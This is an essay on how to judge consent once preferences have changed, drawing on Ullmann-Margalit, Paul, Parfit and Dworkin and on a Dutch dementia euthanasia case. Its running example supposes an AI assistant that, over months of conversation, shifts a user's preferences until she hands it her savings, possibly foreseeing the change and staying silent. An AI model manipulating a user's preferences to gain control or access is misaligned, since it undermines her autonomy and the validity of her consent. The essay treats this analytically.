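# Judging agreement after preferences have changed: the earlier self, the later self, or a compromise

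## When preferences change before agreement is given

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon may operate on a patient who consents, but the same operation without consent is an assault. People may change their minds, so someone who refuses in spring can still validly agree in winter. But when the party seeking the agreement has changed the other person's preferences in the meantime, it is unclear whether to judge the agreement by the earlier preferences, the later ones or some combination of the two. Philosophers, doctors, economists and AI researchers have all faced versions of this problem.

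In an invented case, a woman uses an AI assistant for letters, recipes and tax forms. It offers to manage her savings too, which would mean moving money between accounts and funds without asking her each time. She refuses because she likes to decide where her money goes. Over the next eight months she talks to the assistant most evenings, often about money, and gradually cares less about deciding. The assistant repeats the offer, and she accepts.

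In this example, only her preferences have changed. The fees, the assistant's investment record and the size of her savings are the same as in the first month, and she knew all of them then. She reasons as well as she ever did. She has reread the early conversations, can see that talking with the assistant changed her, and doesn't mind. Her old attachment to control does not come back when she goes a month without the assistant.

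### Preferences, utilities and selves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. Because preferences are subjective, the user in the savings case can prefer to keep control even if keeping control isn't better. Her preference is also comparative, so her refusal shows only how she ranks two arrangements, and she may still like the assistant very much.

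Utility puts numbers on such rankings. Suppose that in the first month she assigns a utility of 6 to keeping control and 5 to handing it over. By the eighth month, keeping control has dropped to 4, while handing it over is still at 5. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so 600 and 5 would describe the first month equally well. On a cardinal scale, the size of the gaps matters too. Averaging the values of two selves requires a cardinal scale, which theorists usually construct from a person's choices among gambles. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but it now represents only preferences, so these numbers don't predict how happy she will be.

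Preferences are endogenous when they depend on what a person has chosen, consumed or encountered. Researchers have modelled several ways this happens, including imitation, parental influence and habit. Eight months of evening conversation could also change a person's preferences.

A "self" is a person during a period when her preferences stay the same. The user has an earlier self who refuses and a later self who accepts, but the term doesn't imply that they are two people. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that such selves can last for years.

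### New information, higher costs and temptation

Many people refuse an offer and later accept it because they have learned something, and this raises none of the same problems. Suppose the user's value of 5 for handing over control is an average: she thinks the assistant is equally likely to invest well, which she values at 9, and badly, which she values at 1. She then reads an independent audit and raises the chance of its investing well to 80 per cent. Handing over control is now worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 to her, more than the 6 she gives to keeping it. She now prefers to hand over control, although she still values good investing, bad investing and keeping control at 9, 1 and 6.

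The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a general model of this kind of switch in 1977. In his model, the utility of an option X, written U(X), is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of all the complete possible situations in which X holds. Learning that A is true changes the probabilities but not the utilities of the complete situations, so the person then values X at U(A and X). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes such belief-driven changes from "valuational" ones, in which the basic evaluations themselves change. The savings case is valuational because the value of control has fallen from 6 to 4, while the chance that the assistant invests well is still one half.

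The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker would have doubted that description. They argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changing prices and incomes, can explain habit, addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. Pettigrew illustrates this idea with someone who prefers the rollercoaster at twenty and the vintage steam train at ninety, but who wanted the most physical pleasure all along. On a similar reading, the user always wanted peace of mind, and managing her own money no longer gives her that. This may be true of some real users, but it is hard to defend as a claim about every case. Models that attribute preference changes to changes in belief work only under fairly strong constraints, and ordinary ideas such as refining one's taste or curbing an appetite make little sense unless preferences can really change.

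Rising costs can also produce an agreement that looks like a change of preference. If the user's bank began to charge for every transfer she made herself, she might hand over her savings to avoid the charges while still wishing she could keep control for free. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to illustrate the difference. A fox who gives up because the climb is too tiring still prefers having the grapes, other things equal. His preference has changed only if he would now refuse grapes within easy reach. In an intermediate case, the fox can't get the grapes and so persuades himself that they are sour. His belief has changed without evidence, and Enoch does not treat this as an ordinary response to information. A user who talked herself into thinking she was hopeless with money would be in the same position, but the user in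 the savings case has formed no such belief.

Temptation changes preferences for a shorter time than in the savings case. In Pettigrew's example, he is at work at one o'clock and prefers five minutes on social media to none, and none to thirty. Five minutes after logging on, he wants the full thirty. By 1:31 he has logged off and his original ranking has returned, so he has spent half an hour on the option he ranked last both before and afterwards. Most people favour the one o'clock preferences. Pettigrew suggests this is perhaps because the change is short and lasts only as long as the situation that causes it, and he notes that people are less ready to favour the earlier preferences when a change is lasting and profound.

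The user's month away from the assistant rules out temptation of this sort. Her change is closer to another of Pettigrew's examples, in which a recruit who values self-direction joins the police and slowly adopts the conformist values of the job. Her change is gradual and lasting, and it follows from her choice to keep talking to the assistant, not from a single momentous choice of the kind the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called a big decision.

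### The usual conditions of valid consent

In medical ethics, where most of the theory of consent comes from, consent is valid when a person has enough capacity and information to decide and agrees voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that consent always covers an act under some description. A man who agrees to a cancer examination, for example, has agreed to be touched for that purpose. The user has agreed to let the assistant move her savings around without asking her each time.

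Her agreement seems to meet all three conditions. She has the same capacity as when she refused, and nobody questioned it then. She knows the fees, the record and the risks, and she understands how her preferences changed better than most people understand their own tastes. Her agreement also seems voluntary, since no one has threatened her and she can keep using the assistant for recipes if she declines.

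The user's consent differs from the standard examples of involuntary consent because she wants what she is signing. In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew describes a patient whose family has threatened to cut her off unless she signs the form for a risky operation. The threat gives the patient a reason to sign something she may not want, and a surgeon who knows about it does wrong by starting the operation. If anything improper happened in the user's case, it was in how she came to want what she is signing.

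One could stretch voluntariness to cover that, but one would then have to say which influences invalidate an agreement. Nearly everyone's preferences are partly shaped by outside influence, so a rule that disqualified all of it would leave almost no valid consent. Bioethicists have not settled even much smaller cases, such as how far a doctor undermines consent by placing the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis. So the three conditions don't settle the savings case. If they are enough, the assistant may take over the account, but there may be a further condition about where preferences come from.

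A refusal has to meet fewer conditions than an agreement. A patient's refusal of an intervention in her body often binds the doctor even if the patient lacks the information or capacity to authorise it. Similarly, the user's initial refusal would probably have bound the assistant however poorly she had thought it through, so only her later agreement has to be tested.

### Three questions about one agreement

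The question of whether the user's agreement was a good one may be about her welfare, her rationality, or what the assistant may now do.

How we assess her welfare depends on which view of welfare we take. If welfare consists in material conditions, we look at how her savings do and what they buy her. If it is a state of mind such as happiness, we look at how she feels. A third view identifies welfare with the satisfaction of a person's wishes. Only this view requires us to choose between her earlier and later selves, because what she wanted when she refused conflicts with what she wanted when she accepted.

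Rationality means choosing well by some set of values. Under expected utility theory, the usual theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest total after multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, as was done above. By that theory the user chose rationally both times, since control scored 6 against 5 in the first month and 4 against 5 in the eighth. Deciding whether to continue the evening conversations was harder, and she may not have noticed making that decision. If she had foreseen in the first month how the conversations would change her values, which values should she have used to decide?

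In an example from OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, a man who loves Disney World can buy a one-year pass that becomes valid when he turns 80. If he considers only his present values, he will pay a high price for something he will hardly want at 80. In a second example, the same man must write a will that he can never change, and he plans to leave everything to an effective health charity. He expects to move to the political right as he ages, and he sees no reason to let a later self whose views he abhors decide where the money goes. His later values seem relevant to the pass but much less relevant to the will.

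Enoch explains consent's power to give permission by the value of autonomy, which he divides into sovereignty and nonalienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine how it goes. She can have one without the other. For example, stopping a weak-willed person from acting against her own principles may bring her life closer to her commitments, but it takes the last word away from her. The user plainly had the last word when she accepted, but whether her deep commitments determined the result depends on which month's commitments one means.

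A standard that works for one question can fail on another. A doctor may not carry out a substantial procedure on a capable adult who refuses it, even if it would help her, and even if she had repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind. Her latest preference therefore determines what the doctor may do, but not how well her life goes, since none of the main theories of well-being implies that getting a patient's informed consent always makes her life better. Pettigrew (2024) similarly separates these questions in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* He asks when others may interfere with choices based on preferences that people form because their options are limited, and takes no position on whether the answer carries over to well-being.

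### Six standards

Five standards for judging the user's agreement refer to her earlier self, her later self, both, or the path between them, and a sixth refers to neither self.

| Standard | What it judges by | The savings agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-change | The preferences she had before the change | It fails, because the self who refused the offer would refuse it again. |
| Post-change | The preferences she has after the change | It stands, because she now prefers to hand over control. |
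| Two-sided | Only what both the earlier and the later preferences approve | It fails, because her earlier self objects. |
| Aggregate | A weighted average of the values of her earlier and later selves | With the numbers above, equal weights produce a tie at 5, so whichever self gets more weight decides. |
| Process | How her preferences changed, whatever either self now says | It depends on what the assistant did for eight months, and open argument might pass where steady flattery would not. |
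| Objective good | What is good for her independently of both selves | It depends on what she gains in security and loses in independence, whether or not she cares about either. |

Neither arrangement meets the two-sided standard, because the earlier self rejects handing over control and the later self would rather not keep it. Pettigrew finds the same problem in a proposal about temptation, which says that a person should adopt whichever plan she will consider best at every time. In his social media example, there is no such plan. Someone who applies the two-sided standard needs a rule for what happens when the selves disagree. If the rule is that things stay as they are, the user keeps control of her savings, as her earlier self wanted.

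Asking the user which preferences she would prefer to have, as a seventh standard, would still require choosing between her earlier and later answers. Pettigrew objects that these second-order preferences, as philosophers call them, often change along with the first-order ones. In the first month the user would probably have said that she wanted to remain someone who looks after her own money, but in the eighth she is glad to have stopped.

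## Deciding to become a parent: Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions

People who decide to have a child often know that the decision will change what they care about. No outside party has to be involved whose methods would need examining, so the only question is whether the earlier or the later self should judge the result. Ullmann-Margalit (1985) argued in *Opting* that the usual theory of rational choice has no answer for decisions like this. She compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. In her "small" decisions, the chooser has no reason to prefer any option, as when taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. Big decisions are at the other end, and she limits them to choices about one's own life, so a statesman's decision to go to war doesn't count, however much depends on it.

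### Opting, converting and drifting

A big decision meets four conditions. It is likely to change the chooser's core beliefs and utilities more or less abruptly, whereas growing older changes them gradually. It is irrevocable, meaning that going back is impossible or prohibitively difficult. The chooser knows both of these things and believes she has a real choice between at least two options. Finally, the option she rejects keeps what Ullmann-Margalit calls a shadow presence, and she may still compare her life with it years later.

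A decision can be irrevocable partly because reversing it is costly and partly because it changes what the person wants. A man who emigrates can usually buy a ticket home, but if living abroad has changed what he wants, going back won't restore his old wants. Ullmann-Margalit says he can wish to be back in his earlier state only in the way that one can wish to be a Rothschild.

Ullmann-Margalit calls making a big decision "opting" and distinguishes it from converting and drifting by what the person believes at the time.

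| | Believes there is a real choice | Believes the change is big and irrevocable | A possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes | Edward VIII giving up the throne to marry |
| Converting | No | Yes | St Paul |
| Drifting | Yes | No | Effi Briest's brief affair, in Fontane's novel |

Because these labels depend on the chooser's own view, an observer can't always tell from the act alone which one applies. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, and Ullmann-Margalit treats such cases as ordinary decisions or occasionally as opting. A convert in her sense feels compelled, and afterwards regards his former life as wrong or even wicked. His approval of the conversion is weak evidence that his new life is better, because if condemning the old life is part of converting, he will approve either way.

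### Why ordinary rational choice falls short

Ullmann-Margalit takes her account of rational choice from the social theorist Jon Elster. On this account, a rational action is the best way to satisfy all of a person's desires, given the beliefs she has formed on the available evidence, and both the desires and the beliefs must be consistent. Ullmann-Margalit calls these desires and beliefs the person's rationality base. A conscientious person can decide whether to have a child in this way, and can include her present beliefs about how she will feel later. Ullmann-Margalit grants that nobody could do better. But the decision replaces the rationality base from which the person made it.

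Decision theory can handle some changes of mind. Under a rule that Richard Jeffrey developed, a person who changes her confidence in one proposition can work out her new confidence in others:

new P(B) = new P(A) × P(B given A) + new P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Suppose a man thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he will stop going out in the evenings if his baby sleeps badly, and a 30 per cent chance if it sleeps well. If he considers good and bad sleep equally likely, the overall chance that he will stop is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If he then hears that babies in his family are terrible sleepers and raises the chance of bad sleep to 80 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The calculation works because his 90 and 30 per cent estimates have stayed the same.

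Ullmann-Margalit argues that in a big decision, so many beliefs and desires change at once, along with the connections between them, that the chooser can't calculate her later rationality base from her present one. Ullmann-Margalit likens this change to a gestalt switch, in which the same drawing suddenly looks like something else.

Ullmann-Margalit concludes only that "rational" in the sense of "optimal" doesn't apply to these cases. People who opt aren't thereby irrational, since to be irrational they would have to ignore some rational way of choosing, and there may be none. She leaves open whether they can at least choose reasonably, but she suggests one reasonable strategy, which is to break the big step into small reversible ones. For example, a couple may live together before marrying, and a professor with an offer from abroad may first go for a term.

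The professor's trial term could help by teaching him what life there is like or by turning him into someone who likes living there, and these effects are hard to tell apart. He still decides by his original values only in the first case. The strategy is of little use to prospective parents because they can't have a child on a trial basis.

### The man who feared becoming dull

In a note to the later version of her essay *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it, and asks whether he chose right: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

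Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Old Person rates a life without children at 7 and life as a dull father at 3, while New Person rates them at 4 and 8. By Old Person's values, having the child was a mistake that lost four points, and by New Person's it was a gain of four. Her question is hard because these judgments conflict even though each set of values is consistent and neither man has miscalculated.

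Their beliefs don't settle it either. Old Person thinks a dinner spent discussing nursery schools is a wasted evening, while New Person thinks it is an evening with friends discussing something that matters. They could watch a recording of the dinner and both feel confirmed. A neutral judge would need beliefs and desires of his own, and any he borrowed from one of them would favour that one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, proposes aggregating the two selves' utilities, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

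If welfare is a state of mind, the man's later happiness very nearly answers the question. But treating it as decisive means adopting a view of what matters that Old Person rejected when he was choosing. He wasn't afraid of being miserable. He may well have noticed that his friends were content, and he still didn't want to be like them.

The story also fits awkwardly with part of the 1985 argument, which relied on the chooser's inability to foresee who he would be. This man correctly predicted the preferences he would acquire, and there is still no agreed way to judge his choice. So better forecasts wouldn't remove the conflict between earlier and later selves.

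### Preferences about preferences

Ullmann-Margalit supposes that second-order preferences are crucial to understanding the man's story. Old Person preferred an interesting life and also preferred not to become someone who wanted a dull one. If that second preference expressed his considered view of himself, it might deserve more authority than what he enjoyed at either time.

This works for some people. A smoker may crave cigarettes but wish she didn't. If she still wishes that after a relapse, her earlier and later selves disagree about smoking tonight but agree about which desire she should have, and their agreement can settle the matter. If the father had kept wishing he were less dull, the same reasoning would count against his choice.

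New Person approved of having his new preferences. His second-order preferences had changed along with his first-order ones, as Pettigrew warns they often do. Appealing to his third-order preferences, about which second-order preferences to have, helps only if those stayed fixed, and nothing guarantees that they did. One could insist on his original second-order preferences, but that would again judge him by the standard he held before the change.

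### Not knowing what it will be like

L. A. Paul raises a separate difficulty about what the chooser can know. On her account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience can transform someone in two ways. It transforms them epistemically if it teaches them what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. It transforms them personally if it changes things such as their core preferences and life goals. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative, while becoming a parent, Paul's standard example, is transformative in both ways.

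Suppose a woman tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining how each life would feel and giving it a number. She can find out the chance of a healthy birth and what nurseries cost. But according to Paul, she can't find out beforehand how having her own child will feel to her, so she has no utility to multiply by the probabilities. Her problem differs from that of the father in Ullmann-Margalit's example, whose earlier and later selves give conflicting values to the same life.

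Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery. The woman can ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become, without having to know whether she will enjoy it. If she does want to find out, having a child can be rational. Remaining childless can also be rational if she would rather keep the life she knows. In *Choosing the self we want to be*, Paul similarly advises people facing an unknowable future to bear in mind who they are and who they want to become.

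This way of choosing between selves is less neutral than it looks, because the curiosity belongs to the earlier self. The later self may not think the discovery was worth the sacrifice. The proposal is a version of the pre-change standard that gives a special role to one present desire, the desire to find out. It also does little for the man who feared becoming dull, since he had a fair idea of who he would become and didn't like it. If he was also slightly curious, he would have to weigh the curiosity against the dislike, which requires the utilities that Paul says we can't always assign.

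A common reply to Paul is that people can know a good deal about parenthood in advance. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman points to those who have looked after a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Others mention babysitting, raising a cat, and the familiar effects of too little sleep and money. Paul answers Harman that someone with enough of this experience may already know what parenthood is like, so having a child isn't transformative for her. This answer is consistent with Paul's definition, but it means that her problem may arise for an only child and not for the eldest of six. The appeal to prior experience is weakest for changes such as gaining or losing a sense, because the chooser may have had no similar experience.

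Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative decisions*, question whether people choose by imagining how an experience will feel. Their data indicate that this subjective value often plays only a minor role in the choice, and they conclude that people have a good chance of choosing rationally. A man who wants a child so that someone will take over the family farm doesn't need to know how fatherhood feels. This is a good answer to Paul, but it doesn't help with Ullmann-Margalit's problem, because the man may no longer care about the farm ten years later.

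### What people say about their own big decisions

Psychologists have only recently begun to study such decisions directly. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri (2023) recruited American adults online and asked them to describe the ten biggest decisions of their lives. After he removed answers that didn't seem sincere, 658 people remained. They rated each decision on 11 dimensions, including how much advice they had sought, how hard the decision was to undo and how good it seemed in retrospect, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

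Having a child was among the five most common decisions, along with starting a new job, getting married, pursuing a degree and buying a home. It was also among those people ranked as most important and judged to be very good. Almost every category of decision scored above the midpoint, however, so the good rating for having a child may give little support to the post-change standard. Camilleri mentions some reasons to expect high scores, including that unpleasant feelings about past events tend to fade faster than pleasant ones, and that people often come to like an option more once they have chosen it, especially after a difficult choice.

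His ratings of how good a decision was come entirely from later selves, and none of the 11 dimensions records whose values people consulted when they decided. A parent who chose well by her original values and a parent whose values changed to fit the child could both give a rating of 5. The results on reversibility are similarly ambiguous. Decisions that were easier to undo generally received better ratings, but the opposite was true for marriage. That could be because people find good marriages harder to leave or because they grow fond of what they can't easily leave, and a correlation can't distinguish these explanations.

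The psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger and three colleagues have looked more directly at the choice between selves. In *Shahar Hechtlinger*, an interview about the work published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, she explains that they drew examples of strategies from books, blog posts and news articles in which people described transformative decisions. Many of the strategies take the perspective of the current self. A few take that of a future or ideal self, as when someone imagines looking back from the end of life. Their paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, so it doesn't show how many people use each strategy. A later study of Hechtlinger's found that people often use simpler strategies for themselves than they recommend to others, but this finding leaves open whose values the strategies serve.

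The evidence so far shows that people can choose from either perspective and are mostly pleased afterwards. But even knowing exactly how many people consult their future selves would not show that they should.

### When somebody else brings the change about

The woman in the savings case came closest to drifting. Each evening she knowingly decided to talk to the assistant, but she didn't see that the conversations might together change how much she valued control. She didn't opt, because she faced no single momentous choice, and she didn't convert, because she never felt that she had no alternative.

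Even so, drifting fits this case only loosely. Ullmann-Margalit's drifters take their own small steps, and she doesn't discuss anyone planning those steps for them. She does discuss turning points that come from outside, but she excludes them from opting. Her examples, such as an accident, a death in the family or a military draft, are mostly sudden, and none of them aims at changing what a person wants. A change can also be too passive to count as drifting. If the assistant had altered the user's preferences through the wording of its recipes, the user would have made no relevant decisions.

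Ullmann-Margalit adds that when an informed spectator can see that a drifter is really facing a big decision, the drifter may sometimes be deceiving himself. That diagnosis depends on the spectator only watching. If the assistant could tell where the conversations were leading and kept quiet, it would be at least partly responsible for the user's failure to notice. Ullmann-Margalit classifies people by what they believe about their own decisions, so a woman who drifts away from managing her money after months on investment forums falls into the same category as one whose adviser steered her away from it. Whether someone steered her may matter more for judging consent than anything the two women have in common.

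Suppose the assistant had told the user in the first month that people who talk to it every evening tend to lose interest in managing their own money. She could then have tried talking to it for a few weeks and stopping for a few weeks, much as the professor tries a term abroad. If she believed the change would be deep and lasting, she would have been close to opting. The warning would have removed one objection to her later agreement, but we still wouldn't know which self should judge that agreement.

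## Promises and medical directives that bind a later self

Some people try to bind their later selves before their values change, by signing a document or asking for a promise that the later self cannot cancel. These are the strongest cases for the pre-change standard, because the earlier self foresaw the change, disliked it and took steps against it.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals can fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him,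 and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self.

In middle age, Parfit's Russian loses his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and releases her from her promise. Normally that would be enough, since most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. The usual exceptions involve clouded judgment. If a man has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes, his later begging for one doesn't cancel the request, because he is begging out of addiction. But the Russian isn't addicted, in pain or unusually tempted, and Parfit supposes that his wife doesn't doubt his judgment. She can then think that the promise still binds her only if the man releasing her is not, in some sense, the man she made it to.

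Parfit finds such a sense in the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, psychological connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits are what matters in a person's survival, and they can vary in number and strength. The rival Simple View treats identity as a further fact that holds completely or not at all. Parfit compares people to nations. Someone who knows how far the Norman Conquest changed England's people and political system has nothing left to find out about whether the nation survived. Historians still find it useful to distinguish medieval England from post-imperial England, and the wife can likewise distinguish the young man she married from the cynic he became. Her promise then resembles a promise to a dead man to look after his children, because nobody is left who can cancel it.

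Parfit claims that the wife's way of thinking is more plausible on the Complex View than on the Simple View. He denies that the Complex View entails it, and he doesn't claim that the Russian literally turns into someone else. He also requires the connections between the two selves to be markedly weak, so a changed preference isn't enough. After eight months of evening conversations, the user in the savings case still has nearly all her old memories, plans and traits, so Parfit's argument gives her earlier self very little independent standing.

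Dividing the Russian into two selves also weakens the young man's position. If the older man is too distant to speak for the younger, it is unclear why the younger may give away land that only the older will own. Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, asks the same question about living wills. He suggests that earlier selves may earn a say through their sacrifices, for instance by building up the estate that a later self wants to leave to somebody new. The young Russian has not built up an estate, because he is waiting to inherit one.

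Parfit notes that a person who makes a promise on behalf of all his later selves can plausibly bind only his present self. So the wife has the obligation, and the older man does nothing wrong by asking. Parfit says she might feel that she has obligations to two different people, which does not imply that the older man's wishes count for nothing.

The politics of the example also make it more persuasive, since most readers will be pleased that the peasants get the land. Suppose instead that a young landowner fears he will turn socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. At sixty he wants to give it to the families who farm it, and she refuses because she promised. She has done what the first wife did, but her loyalty to the young man is harder to admire. If that is right, the first story appeals to readers partly because its outcome is good by the objective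 good standard, which makes it weaker evidence for siding with the earlier self.

### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska on dementia

An advance directive is a written instruction about medical care for a time when its author can no longer decide. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, made the best-known case for obeying such directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She read mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and she enjoyed her peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she caught after developing dementia. If she now had pneumonia, for example, they would have to decide whether to give her antibiotics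 that would probably cure it.

Dworkin first argues from autonomy. He rejects the view that people should make their own decisions simply because they know their own interests best, since others must let them decide even when they knowingly act against those interests. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, he argues, so her earlier decision keeps its authority over her present wishes. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He accepts that doctors might have other reasons to save a woman who plainly enjoys her life, but thinks doing so would violate her autonomy.

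His other argument concerns her welfare. People have experiential interests in enjoying things, which for many include watching football, and in avoiding pain. They also have critical interests in living the kind of life they think good, which usually includes being close to their children. Critical interests can survive even when a person is no longer aware of them, much as a dead woman's reputation can still matter to how her life went. So if the younger Margo thought that ending her life in dementia would spoil it, the antibiotics may be bad for her even though she will enjoy the extra time they give her.

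The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin overestimates both the directive and the interests behind it. People often sign directives with little information about dementia. They may not know that a patient can be content, and nobody is required to tell them, as a surgeon is required to explain an operation. By the time they could learn it from experience, they can no longer revise the document. Dresser also doubts that most people care about the shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes, since many take life as it comes. The patient can still feel pleasure and fear, but her former critical interests mean nothing to her. Dresser also uses Parfit's point about identity, but to opposite effect. If few psychological connections remain, it is unclear why this particular former person should decide what happens to the patient.

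The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in 1999. She agrees with Dworkin that values deserve more deference than likes, but thinks people with dementia keep their values for longer than he supposes. On her account, to value something a person must think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her sense of her own worth often depends on it. The person doesn't need to remember her whole life or plan next year. A patient who insists on helping with research because it is important work, and who looks down on the games at the day centre, still values something even if he couldn't say what day it is. Jaworska thinks such a patient keeps authority over what matters to him, and that carers should help him work out how to get it. Her argument doesn't apply to a patient who has only likes and dislikes left, and Margo may be one.

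So Dworkin and Jaworska disagree partly about a factual question, what dementia does to people's values. The Dutch ethicists Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, think that patients are unlikely to develop new values, and cite the view that dementia takes preferences away without replacing them. Dementia would then differ from the savings case, in which the user gains a settled preference for leaving her money to someone else. Pettigrew is more willing to see new preferences in dementia. A former lawyer who now loves colouring may be paying attention to something he was once too busy to notice.

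Pettigrew also separates a patient's beliefs from her desires. Dementia makes people worse at predicting what their choices will lead to, which is a good reason to help them choose but a weaker reason to replace what they want. A nurse can correct a patient who refuses a blanket because she wrongly thinks it is wet, but has no error to correct if the patient refuses because she likes the cold. Pettigrew draws on twenty years of helping to run a club for adults with cognitive disabilities, where carers are rarely tempted to dismiss what members want. The members have no earlier, more capable selves to be compared with. But they also have no earlier wishes that carers could betray, whereas Margo's earlier wishes are what make her case hard.

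### The Dutch euthanasia case

In October 2012 doctors diagnosed a Dutch woman with Alzheimer's disease, and shortly afterwards she signed a request for euthanasia with a clause about dementia. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home, and she was determined to avoid living in one. The legal scholar Martin Buijsen, in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (2022), compares two versions of the clause. In the original she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still "somewhat competent". In 2015 she rewrote the clause. She still ruled out a nursing home, but she now wanted euthanasia at her request, when she thought the time was right.

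She told her general practitioner several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to go into a home, but never asked to have it right then. By the end of 2015 she was often saying at home that she wanted to die, always adding "but not now". In January 2016 the general practitioner judged that she could no longer decide about euthanasia, and she moved to a nursing home soon afterwards.

There she roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors and windows until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. Yet one doctor who saw her found her cheerful. When the home's geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things weren't that bad yet. The geriatrician consulted her family, her earlier doctors and two independent physicians, and concluded that she was suffering unbearably. In April 2016 the geriatrician slipped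 a sedative into her coffee and began the euthanasia without discussing it with her. The woman drew back when the drip went in. She woke during the injection and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the geriatrician finished.

Five bodies then judged what the geriatrician had done.

| Body | Result | On the written request | On what the woman said and did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional review committee | Due care lacking | The two clauses conflicted, so the doctor should have been cautious | Her movements might have been resistance, and the doctor should have stopped |
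| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | An irreversible act needs an unambiguous request | Patients with dementia can still refuse, and the doctor should have tried to discuss it with her |
| Central disciplinary board | Warning | Agreed with the regional board | Agreed, but gave the doctor credit for her thorough inquiries |
| District Court of The Hague | Acquittal | Clear enough in the light of her conversations with doctors and family | The doctor had no duty to ask a patient who couldn't understand the question |
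| Supreme Court | Upheld the acquittal and set aside the warning | Doctors may look beyond the literal wording | Words spoken after losing capacity don't automatically withdraw a request |

Much of the disagreement was about what her earlier self had wanted. She was still competent when she rewrote the clause in 2015, and one can read her changes as keeping the choice of when to have euthanasia for herself. The District Court replied that this reading would make the document useless, since it would only announce that she might ask for euthanasia later. That is a reasonable argument about why people write directives, but it doesn't explain why she changed hers, and Buijsen points out that nobody ever found out.

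Her later wishes were no clearer. Anyone applying the post-change standard would have to choose between her saying twenty times a day that she wanted to die and her telling the geriatrician that it wasn't that bad yet. She may not even have understood what the geriatrician was asking. The regional disciplinary board also objected to the geriatrician's statement that she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said no, and that objection doesn't depend on how the patient's wishes are interpreted.

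The appeal to the Supreme Court served to clarify the law and could not affect the acquittal, because the court's decisions in such appeals have no legal consequences for the parties (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020). The court held that a doctor may grant a patient's request if she specifically asked in writing for euthanasia in the event of dementia so advanced that she could no longer express her will. She must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. But the doctor must refuse if her behaviour or words show that her actual condition doesn't match the one she wrote about.

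So Dutch law combines the pre-change standard with a check on the patient's present welfare. This differs from the two-sided standard because the later self has to be suffering but doesn't have to approve. If Margo had asked for euthanasia in writing but was now content, she could not receive it in the Netherlands.

Asscher and van de Vathorst would go further and follow the directive even without visible suffering, although they admit that many Dutch doctors would object. They reason that its author would or should have considered that she might end up demented and happy, and that she wanted to avoid that too. Dresser's objection applies if she never considered it, because following her directive would then enforce a decision she didn't make.

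Asscher and van de Vathorst also observe that the law has to treat the earlier and later patient as one person, because otherwise the earlier patient could never speak for the later one. The wife in Parfit's Russian example has to assume the opposite, because her husband is of sound mind and she can refuse his later request only by regarding him as a different person. It is therefore hard to use both arguments together to defend the earlier self's authority.

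Buijsen criticises the Supreme Court for relying entirely on the parliamentary history of the Euthanasia Act and never mentioning fundamental rights. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that permits euthanasia must protect people who can't decide freely and with full understanding. Buijsen grants that the court's interpretation may be the best one, but thinks the court failed to show this.

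### Guidance since 2020

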